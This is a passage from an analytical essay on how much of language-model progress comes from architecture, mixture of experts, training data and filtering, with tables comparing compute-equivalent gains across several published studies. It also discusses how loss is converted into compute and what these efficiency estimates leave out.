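The estimates also depend on what the comparison holds equal. Tian and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model saved compute but had 17.5 billion total parameters, almost three times as many as the dense model it was compared with, and all of them take up memory. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) held total parameters, training compute and data equal. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters per token can then process five times as many tokens for the same compute, and Li and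 colleagues supplied the extra tokens by reusing data. They found that mixture of experts still outperformed dense models if the fraction of active parameters was in a suitable range. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from extra memory, but the result doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain to compare with the 2× or the 7×.

For a history that ends in 2023, an estimate between 2× and 7× seems reasonable, because fine-grained experts came into use only later. For current models, 7× is better supported.

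### The effect on architecture's share

If mixture of experts gives a larger gain, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a smaller share of progress, but architecture as a whole accounts for a larger share. The table applies three values for this gain to Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2023 and leaves their other estimates unchanged.

| Gain from mixture of experts | Total gain | LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | Compute allocation | Changes since 2017, including mixture of experts |
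|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3,360× | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 7× | 11,800× | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| 20× | 33,600× | 56% | 13% | 31% |

The last two architectural columns together rise from 84 to 87 percent of the log total. More importantly, changes after the transformer account for over a quarter of architectural progress at 7×, whereas at 2× almost all of it came from the transformer itself. Most of the later contribution comes from an idea that researchers first used between LSTM layers in 2017 and were still improving years later.

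If the gain grows with compute, that would also weaken one of Gundlach and colleagues' illustrations. They point out that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows rapid progress when measured against LSTMs but none against dense transformers, because the gain over dense transformers is always 2×. If that gain instead rises by 15 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute budgets grow about fourfold a year, progress relative to dense transformers is slow but not zero, at about 9 percent a year.

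In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) attributes an even larger share of the cumulative gain, perhaps 99 percent, to changes that help at large scale, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the paper he co-wrote with Sanderson give 86 to 89 percent. That figure still depends on the paper's doubtful estimate of 20–50× for the transformer.

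### Byrnes's limit of 10× since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have contributed less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts changes to architecture, optimizers and tokenizers, but not the transformer itself, the Chinchilla correction, data, methods for long texts or better use of hardware.

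Byrnes got this rough estimate by multiplying three factors: 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for tricks they did not examine. He first put the total at 3× to 5× in the original version of his post, then raised it after readers objected. He describes himself as far from an expert on the subject.

As a sanity check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of roughly 600. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better data 8×, the core algorithm 5× and other optimizations 2.5×. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, and many other combinations would work as well.

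One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that the Muon optimizer alone is worth about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and that these techniques came later. The objection still applies to the post, because its estimate runs to 2026. Still, results from Narang and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues suggest that many techniques combined can add much less than their number implies.

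The same commenter pointed to Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021, which used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Nothing in the published method obviously explains the difference, so undisclosed improvements might. Byrnes thinks data is at least as likely an explanation, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books, but the example doesn't show which of the two is right.

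Another reader asked whether the experiments behind the estimate were too small to detect improvements that matter at scale. Tian and colleagues' results support this concern for mixture of experts. Replacing Byrnes's 3× with their 7× raises his product from about 9× to 21×, which exceeds his limit. The limit is easier to defend for everything else, where his allowances multiply to about 3×. Patel and Han's experiments also support it, with a gain of 3.7× from model recipes between 2019 and 2025.

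## Gains from data compared with gains from models

If changes to models since 2018 have saved as little compute as Byrnes argues, better training text may have saved more. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two sources of savings, and Gundlach and colleagues trained every network on the same web pages. In September 2026, Patel and Han crossed model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with training texts from the same years. They found that the newer texts saved about three times as much compute as the newer recipes.

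### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text) for each year. The recipes include training choices, so the result for "models" covers more than architecture. The oldest recipe is from GPT-2, and the newest is from OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Between the two, developers adopted rotary position embeddings, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and several changes that keep training stable.

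The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web. Its developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model and kept the pages it rated highly.

The researchers trained combinations of these with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At about 20 tokens per parameter, these budgets suit models of roughly 30 million to 300 million parameters. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. For each combination and budget, the researchers tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from that combination's corpus. Loss can be used to compare these candidates because they are all trained and tested on the same kind of text.

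Loss doesn't work for comparing corpora. A model trained on patents may have a lower loss than one trained on news articles only because patents repeat stock phrases. If both models predict the same text, the result depends heavily on which corpus is more like that text. Patel and Han therefore compared the models by their average score on OLMES, a set of ten benchmarks.

The compute-equivalent gain is calculated from curves of score against compute. A model trained on the older corpus reaches a certain score with 10^19 FLOP, and the gain is 10^19 FLOP divided by the least compute with which a model trained on the newer corpus reaches the same score. The data gain was 12.0×, which means the newer corpus required only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The gain from model recipes was 3.7×.

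| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (published range) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) | 3.7× |
| Product of the two | about 1.9× | about 44× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) | about 15× |

Patel and Han report 3.24 times more gain from data than from model recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale the lead is smaller, with data accounting for about 66 percent of the 44× gain and model recipes for 34 percent.

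### Why 12× and 3.7× do not make 44×

The joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years. The published ranges are too narrow to explain the shortfall, since the top of the joint range compounds to about 20× and the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26×.

If the separate gains from data and model recipes are both measured from the 2019 corpus and recipe, the credit each receives depends on which change comes first. Switching the corpus first gives 12×, and the new recipe then adds only 1.25×. Switching the recipe first gives 3.7×, and the new corpus then adds about 4×, so data contributes more in either order. A Shapley average of the two orders, taken on a logarithmic scale, credits data with 72 percent of the joint gain and model recipes with 28 percent.

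The shortfall is surprising because Patel and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted the scores with

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This formula accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.88). If every curve were a straight line of score against the logarithm of compute, with the same slope, adding two effects on the score would be the same as multiplying two gains in compute, and the joint gain would be 44×.

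The curves may have different slopes. The gain is how far left one must move along the newer curve before the score falls to the older level, so a steeper curve gives a smaller gain for the same difference in score. If the curve with both improvements were about 40 percent steeper than the curves with one improvement each, and the effects on the score were perfectly additive, the joint gain would be 15× instead of 44×.

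The formula also fits too loosely to predict any one combination reliably. The newest recipe with the newest corpus accounts for only one of the 49 scores, so it could fall well below the sum of its two effects while the formula still fits the rest. Each combination had only one training run, so part of the unexplained 12 percent is noise. If the combined curve really is steeper, the joint gain should grow with compute, whereas a true overlap between the improvements would persist in larger models.

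### Limits of the experiment

The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the most important architectural change. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer at 7.2× and 9.6× in the two versions of their paper. Multiplying the 3.7× gain from models by even the lower figure would raise it to about 27×, well above the 12× from data. This calculation mixes a gain in loss with a gain in benchmark scores and leaves out any improvement in data before 2019, but it shows how much the result depends on the starting year.

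The newest recipe also uses all its parameters for every token, so the 3.7× excludes any gain from mixture of experts. If mixture of experts added another 2×, the total gain from models would be 7.4×. With the 7× that Tian and colleagues found, it would be 26×, though their figure applies to compute budgets a thousand times larger. Patel and Han also held the tokenizer and context length constant, which excludes any gains from improving either one. They argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

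The small scale also hides a gain from data. A compute-optimal run with 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is large enough. With 10^22 FLOP, it would need about 180 billion tokens, or twenty passes over OpenWebText. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the newer corpora's quality but not of their size.

Learning-rate tuning adds uncertainty to the estimated gains from models. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then used a fitted formula to set the rest. For OLMo-2, they used the rates its developers had published for small models. A badly chosen rate for an older recipe would make the progress in models look larger than it was. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed their error bars.

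Some of the intermediate results are odd:

- The NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at every budget up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but worse at 10^19. It still had a lower loss than GPT-2 on educational web pages, so noise in the benchmark scores may be the cause.
- The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText.
- Training the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile was unstable.

The gains for NeoX and the Pile also required extrapolation. These problems affect the year-by-year history more than the 12.0× and 3.7× figures, which compare only the first and last years.

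The Pile's poor result is mainly useful as evidence of what the benchmarks test. The Pile includes research papers, computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary debates, and much of this is of little help with OLMES, which consists mostly of questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han accept that tests of coding or problem-solving would probably reward quite different data. The 12× figure therefore measures how much better the corpora became for tests like OLMES.

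### Filtering text to suit the benchmarks

Other experiments also show large gains from choosing text well. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li and collaborators, compares corpora while keeping the model and training method the same. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the project claims an efficiency gain of about 10× for its best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, but most older web corpora were within 3× of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. This suggests that much of the 12× gain probably came with the recent use of classifiers to select pages, rather than accumulating at a steady 51 percent a year.

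The DataComp-LM team chose its classifier by trying different examples of "good" text and testing the resulting models on benchmarks. The examples that worked best were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions with answers. The benchmarks therefore influenced which text went into the corpus, even though the training text did not include the test questions.

Researchers at Apple made this step explicit in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They compared 10 million web documents with practice questions from the benchmarks, using vectors that represent the meaning of each text. They then trained a small classifier to recognize the documents closest to any of the questions, applied it to the whole collection, and kept the top 10 percent. Across more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, this reduced the compute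 needed by a factor of 2.1 compared with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 compared with the same collection without selection. The ratio suggests that DCLM-Baseline's own selection was worth about 2.2×. The unselected collection had already been through basic cleaning, which may be why the figure is so far below 10×.

Part of the gain came at the expense of broader ability, since the models trained on text chosen to match the tested benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but became less capable overall. When the researchers matched the text to 39 different benchmarks instead, the models still equalled or beat the DCLM-Baseline models on the original benchmarks. Selecting text for a wide range of tests therefore seems to bring real and fairly general improvements, although selecting for only a few tests exaggerates them.

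### Millidge's argument

A year before Patel and Han's experiment, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should separate data from algorithms when they break down the sources of AI progress. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family. He describes its architecture and training setup as practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to a larger corpus with far more text that resembles the tasks developers care about, including synthetic math and code exercises.

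Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child coached for an exam does better than an equally able child without coaching, even if neither has seen the questions. He suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, which nobody tests. He also points to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

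He describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate data quality, because the amount of text also changed. He proposed settling the question by training an older and a newer model design, each on both an older and a newer corpus, with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a larger version of that experiment, using public corpora of mostly filtered web pages. Their result supports his ranking of data above models for the years since 2019, but they did not test the artificial exercises he considers so important.

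In its newsletter, Epoch AI calls Millidge's case for data the best it knows, and adds an argument based on how little models have changed. At its guess of 10× a year for all software progress, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that differences between the two models' algorithms explain so much. But better filtering doesn't explain it either, since the 12× gain Patel and Han attribute to it is less than a fifth of a millionfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

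The loss-based studies are weak evidence for or against Millidge's view. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum discussion of his essay, one reader took Gundlach and colleagues' results to support it. The first version of their paper explained all but a factor of about 3 of Ho and colleagues' total, which might suggest that data contributed at most 3×. The reader withdrew the claim after one of the paper's authors replied that the team had not attributed the remainder to data, and that its gains concern loss, whose relationship to practical abilities is poorly understood. Better data could greatly improve benchmark scores without accounting for any of the unexplained factor, because the total is based on loss.

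### The uncounted cost of the teacher

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). This can make a data gain look larger than the saving in total compute, because standard estimates count the student's training but not the teacher's. The same can happen with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, often one larger than the model trained on it.

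Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an early transformer, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The gain is about 33× if we count only DistilBERT's training. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach that level of performance for the first time.

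The compute used to train the teacher can be spread over several students. If ten students of this kind shared one teacher, each would account for 13 percent of BERT's compute, a gain of about 8×. Whether to count the teacher also depends on the question. A company that already has a large model can leave out the compute used to train it, but someone estimating how much compute it takes to reach a new level of capability for the first time has to include it.

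Writing synthetic text has its own cost. Producing a token takes about two operations for each of the teacher's parameters, and training on it takes about six for each of the student's. For one pass over the text, the ratio is therefore

cost of writing / cost of training = N_teacher / (3 × N_student)

A teacher model with 100 billion parameters uses about 33 times as much compute to generate text as a student model with 1 billion parameters uses to train on it. The teacher's compute per student falls if many students train on the same text. But leaving that compute out of a comparison between two small models can make a gain from more compute look like a gain from better data.

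Patel and Han's 12× figure mostly avoids this problem because they did not investigate synthetic data, and a small classifier takes little compute to run. Estimates from released models are more vulnerable to it. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. It estimates progress of 2× to 5× a year from GPT models including these two. If gpt-oss-20b learned from larger models, that rate partly reflects their compute.

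In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes credits distillation with most of a different trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance. Distillation may not explain every high estimate of training progress, because according to Epoch AI, some studies found extremely fast rates even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

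### Whether data gains shrink in large models

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so junk in its training text displaces something useful, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. A large model also needs more text, and a strict filter may leave so little that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

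The strongest evidence for this comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). They asked which version of a corpus gives the lowest loss when compute is no constraint. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
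| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these filters and similar ones) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (adds removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

Researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version of the dataset, in some cases for many passes, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text. At low compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually became the best, and this happened sooner for larger models.

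Large models even learned from text that looks useless. Mohri and colleagues added web documents to the training data with their words in random order, which leaves little more than a record of which words occur together. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with this scrambled text than without it, in amounts up to several times that of the ordinary text.

However, the experiment puts filtering at a severe disadvantage because DCLM-Baseline starts with only 14 million tokens, which a billion-parameter model has to read many times. This makes it a good test of what happens when text runs out, but a poor guide to training runs that still have plenty. Using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on its RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 300,000 times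 the training compute of Reflection AI's Beam, and the prediction extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested. Basic cleaning should therefore remain worthwhile for a long time.

Stricter filters could stop helping much sooner because they leave less text to train on. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, so training on 23.8 trillion, as Beam did, would take more than six passes through it. Earlier work found that the benefit of repeating text declines after about four passes. Developers who train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run reach that point with even less compute.

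The Apple researchers found that the best filter becomes looser as training compute grows, even when no model has to repeat text. The best filter kept about the top 3 percent of documents at 10^20 FLOP and about 30 percent at 10^23. If that trend continued, it would keep everything by about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and selection would no longer save any compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text from very large collections. Small sets of excellent text lack the variety a model needs.

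Yet the measured gains had not disappeared at the largest budgets in these studies. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports savings of 1.8× to 2.8× over strong existing filters at budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the highest of which is a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. These savings are for benchmark scores, whereas Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss. Both findings could be correct, since Mohri and colleagues cite a study in which a quality classifier improved benchmark results but not loss on high-quality text.

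Better data might also make the scaling curve steeper, in which case its gain would grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which data is an important influence on the scaling exponent, and a 2022 study in which discarding examples by the right method could make error fall faster than any power law. But most differences were moderate in the comparisons of web corpora that they reviewed.

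All of this concerns which existing web pages to keep. Larger collections should help large models more than small ones, which is why Patel and Han expect the Pile to beat OpenWebText eventually. Developers also buy exercises written by experts and generate text for skills that the web covers badly. Large models are less affected by junk, but that doesn't make up for missing material of this kind, so the gain from adding it could persist at scale even if the gain from filtering disappears.

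## Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the gain from architecture range from 3.7× to more than 1,000×. Some of that spread is measurement error, but much of it arises because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | Period | Older → newer method | Training compute (FLOP) | Performance measure | What counts as architecture | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
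| Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Seq2Seq → transformer | 4 × 10^19 (older system) | translation score | every difference between the systems | 61× | – |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | GNMT → transformer | 1.4 × 10^20 (older system) | translation score | every difference between the systems | 9× | – |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 2017 | ConvS2S Ensemble → transformer | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 (newer system) | translation score | every difference between the systems | 20–50× | – |
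| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | other networks → transformers of the same date | 10^25 | perplexity on news and Wikipedia | being a transformer | 9.6× | 23% of 22,000× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | LSTM → transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 1.3 × 10^22 | loss on web pages | the network, less the cost of poor allocation | 352× | 72% of 3,360× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | LSTM → transformer, both well allocated | 1.3 × 10^22 | loss on web pages | the network | 1,300× | 88% of 3,360× |
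| Tian and colleagues | 2025 designs | dense transformer → mixture of experts | 10^22 | loss | the expert layers | over 7× | – |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | GPT-2 recipe → OLMo-2 recipe | 10^19 | ten benchmarks | architecture and training recipe together | 3.7× | 34% of 44× |

A dash means there is no matching total. Patel and Han's 3.7× starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't conflict with the gains from the transformer alone, which range from 9× to 1,300×.

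The gap between the 23 and 72 percent shares comes mostly from differences in the estimated gains, not in the totals. Ho and colleagues' 9.6× gain would still be only a 28 percent share of Gundlach and colleagues' smaller total.

### The choice of reference algorithm

The choice of older method as the baseline can by itself change an estimate a great deal. In translation, the transformers of 2017 were 61× more efficient than Seq2Seq but only 9× more efficient than GNMT.

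The two language-modelling studies also compared the transformer with different networks. Gundlach and colleagues used a generic LSTM of the kind a developer could have built in 2012. Ho and colleagues used every other network in their data, including state space models, a newer family that, like LSTMs, carry a running memory. Their formula compares models of the same date, so a transformer from 2021 is compared with other networks from 2021, which had years more refinement than a 2012 LSTM. That should make their estimate of the transformer's gain smaller.

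The choice of baseline matters even more for a yearly rate of progress. Suppose a developer invents nothing and trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these models improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0 percent when measured against a dense transformer. The second figure is zero because the calculation assumes that mixture of experts gives the same 2× gain over a dense transformer at every scale.

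The estimate changes again when the baseline is a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. If budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives progress against this baseline that is negative up to about 10^19 FLOP and reaches about 70 percent a year between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A one-time correction can therefore produce a measured rate that is negative, zero or very fast.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rapid progress relative to a fixed old method doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current models. Measured progress over the LSTM could continue for as long as compute grows, even if nobody finds a better way to train the models people use now.

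One way around the problem is to hold the target fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy, so that training larger models doesn't raise the measured gain. They suggested that gains of only 2× every five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. But a fixed target becomes easier to reach over time, and the transformer's advantage is small on easy targets. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× gain for the Modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3, compared with more than 1,000× when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets.

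The right reference compute budget depends on the question. The 1,300× figure estimates how much more compute the models of 2023 would have needed without the transformer. The 77× figure, at 2017 budgets, is a better measure of what the transformer's inventors contributed at the time. On a logarithmic scale, 77× is about 61 percent of 1,300×, and the rest came from the growth of compute after the invention.

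### Converting loss into compute

Ho and colleagues converted a 5.4 percent cut in loss into a gain of 9.6× on a curve with no irreducible loss. With one, the same cut converts differently. A cut of 5.4 percent takes a loss of 3.0 to 2.838. With a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, the values that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their Modern Transformer, the gain is

((3.0 − 1.9)/(2.838 − 1.9))^(1/0.093) ≈ 5.5

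The curve's floor makes the cut look bigger, since 0.162 nats is 15 percent of the 1.1 nats that a model could still remove. But the curve is also steeper, so each percent takes less compute to remove.

| Reading of the 5.4 percent cut | Gain |
|---|---|
| Whole loss, no floor, exponent about 0.025 (Ho and colleagues) | 9.6× |
| Whole loss, starting from 3.0, floor 1.9, transformer's exponent of 0.093 | 5.5× |
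| Whole loss, starting from 3.0, floor 1.9, LSTM's exponent of 0.067 | 10.8× |
| Only the loss above 1.9, exponent 0.093 | 1.8× |

The LSTM's exponent is arguably the right one, because the compute-equivalent gain measures how much more compute the older method would need. Using it brings the result back close to 9.6×, but only by coincidence. The last reading treats the 5.4 percent as a cut in "reducible loss", as Ho and colleagues describe it. Their fit has a floor of zero, so all of the loss is reducible.

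If the loss curve has a floor, the conversion also depends on the model's starting loss. On the transformer's curve, a 5.4 percent cut converts to 3.2× from a loss of 4.0 and 15.5× from a loss of 2.5. None of these figures is a correction to the 9.6×, because the floor of 1.9 is for web pages split into GPT-2's tokens, and Wikipedia articles or old newspaper text would have different floors.

The choice of floor matters much less within a single study. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included one, and Gundlach and colleagues found that moving theirs between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total far less than changing the exponents did. The floor becomes a problem when a reader converts a percentage from one study using the curve from another.

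The two teams disagree mostly about how much better transformers predict text, and less about the conversion. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the Modern Transformer's loss is 13 percent lower than the LSTM's at 10^17 FLOP and 17 percent lower at 10^22, rather than 5.4 percent. On Ho and colleagues' flat curve, a 13 percent cut would convert to about 290×. The teams may differ partly because the yearly trend in the statistical study absorbs some of the transformer's advantage, and partly because the LSTM in the experiments was weak.

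### Four losses

Researchers could agree on every loss and still disagree about how much credit architecture deserves. Gundlach and colleagues' fits give the following values for the loss above the floor of 1.9. The values at 10^22 FLOP are extrapolations far beyond the experiments.

| | 10^17 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.26 | 0.78 |
| Difference, from unrounded values | 0.62 | 0.56 |
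| Compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer, as a multiple of the transformer's budget | 37× | 3,200× |

As compute grows, the difference in loss hardly changes, but the compute-equivalent gain grows almost ninetyfold. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 14 percent of the LSTM's loss above the floor. At 10^17 FLOP that is 0.41 nats, so an LSTM needs about one and a half tenfold increases to catch up. At 10^22 FLOP it is only 0.19 nats and shrinks with each further increase, so an LSTM needs three and a half.

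On these curves, a steady difference in loss means that the LSTM and the transformer scale differently. If the LSTM's curve had the transformer's exponent, both losses would shrink by the same proportion and the difference would fall to about 0.2 nats by 10^22 FLOP.

Now suppose the field moves from an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^22, and the loss falls by 2.11 nats. Architecture accounts for 0.56 nats (26 percent) if scale changes first and 0.62 nats (29 percent) if architecture changes first, so the order hardly matters here. Scale accounts for the rest.

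Measured in multiples of compute, architecture's contribution depends heavily on whether architecture or scale is counted first. The final transformer is as good as an LSTM trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the whole change is equivalent to a 320-million-fold increase in compute. If scale is counted first, it contributes 100,000×, which is how much physical compute grew, and architecture contributes 3,200×, or 41 percent of the total on a log scale. If architecture is counted first, it contributes only 37×, or 18 percent, and scale contributes 8.7 million×, even though physical compute grew only 100,000×.

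The remaining factor of 87 requires both the transformer and the compute, so whichever arrives second appears to have produced it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Each cause's share is clear only if the algorithm's gain is the same at every scale.

Neither nats nor multiples of compute can settle how much architecture has contributed. Nats measure how well a model predicts, but not how hard the improvement would have been to get another way. Multiples of compute do measure that, but the alternative they assume is training an LSTM with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which no developer would do. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the curves held to 10^25 FLOP, the difference in loss would shrink to 0.43 nats while the compute gain rose to about 47,000×. The same two curves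 could then be used to argue that architecture matters either less or more in large models.

Outside machine learning, the gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem. Computer scientists don't expect one number to describe the gain from a better sorting method for lists of every length, for example. A survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, cited in Ho and colleagues' preprint, found that algorithmic advances mattered more for larger problems. At a problem size of a million, 30 to 43 percent of the families had outpaced hardware.

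Whether algorithms have outpaced hardware in language models also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement in chips from ten years of Moore's law at 32×. They estimate that algorithmic progress over a similar period could be only about 20× for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP. Even their most inclusive estimate at low compute, which multiplies the 7.9× by rough allowances for data, tokenizers and mixture of experts, is about 76×. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× is about 290 times as large.

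### What counting operations leaves out

All of these gains count arithmetic operations, and several things that an architecture can improve don't appear in that count.

Speed is probably the transformer's most important advantage, but none of the studies measured how much time it saves. During training, a one-layer LSTM needs 2,048 sequential steps to process a passage of 2,048 tokens, while a 32-layer transformer needs 32. Developers can make up some of the difference by training a recurrent network on many passages at once, but each passage still takes the same number of sequential steps.

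The estimates also leave out stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. A failed training run has no useful final loss to compare. Their formal definition allows for a related case, in which the older method levels off before it reaches the target, so the gain is undefined or, loosely speaking, infinite. An average over successful runs therefore omits the cases where the newer method helped most.

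The measured benefit of an optimizer can depend on batch size. In one study, plain gradient descent needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW to train a small transformer in small batches. With more than 128 passages in a batch, the researchers found it nearly impossible to scale the transformer up with plain gradient descent. Large batches are one of the main ways to keep many chips busy at once, so the 1.67× figure is a poor measure of what the optimizer was worth to a company with thousands of chips.

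Long contexts make the transformer more valuable, but average loss on passages of 128 or even 2,048 tokens doesn't measure whether a model can use a whole book. Gundlach and colleagues expect even the gain from rotary position encodings to depend on passage length.

The transformer isn't always more efficient at inference, which means running a finished model. It has to store a key and a value for every token in its context, while an LSTM's memory never grows. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs by letting several queries share the same keys and values. Patel and Han point out that it doesn't show up as a gain in their study, although Llama 3's developers had good reason to adopt it. They also write that leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Those developers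 aren't trying to minimize training compute.

Finally, pre-training loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10× in training compute on some benchmarks, and another that a single post-training method usually gives a gain equivalent to 5× to 30×. Reasoning models also need far more computation to answer each question. Epoch AI suggests that such training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, an architecture that makes large models practical also contributes to the gains from post-training, and no estimate in the table includes that contribution.

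### Making large compute usable

Patel and Han use these omissions to argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for model research. As models, contexts and clusters of chips grow, training fails in new ways. Parameter updates explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and runs become too slow to finish. In their view, researchers created value mainly by removing these limits, which made it possible for developers to use more compute. Ho and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, saying that their 9.6× estimate may be too low if the transformer also made scaling up practical.

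The fitted curves allow a rough test for the transformer. GNMT, a recurrent model, already used about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 2016. In the extreme case where recurrent networks could never have used more than that, an LSTM's loss would not have fallen below about 3.67.

| Budget of the transformer | Reduction from being able to use the whole budget | Further reduction from using it more efficiently |
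|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.44 nats | 0.56 nats |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.94 nats | 0.43 nats |

Even if recurrent networks are assumed to have stayed at their 2016 scale, efficiency contributes more than access to compute at 10^22 FLOP, though less at 10^25. Counting the two in the opposite order changes the numbers but not this result. The assumption also understates how far recurrent networks could have scaled, because faster chips alone would have raised their limit. The argument therefore seems wrong for the transformer at the budgets in Gundlach and colleagues' study, but may be right for the largest models since.

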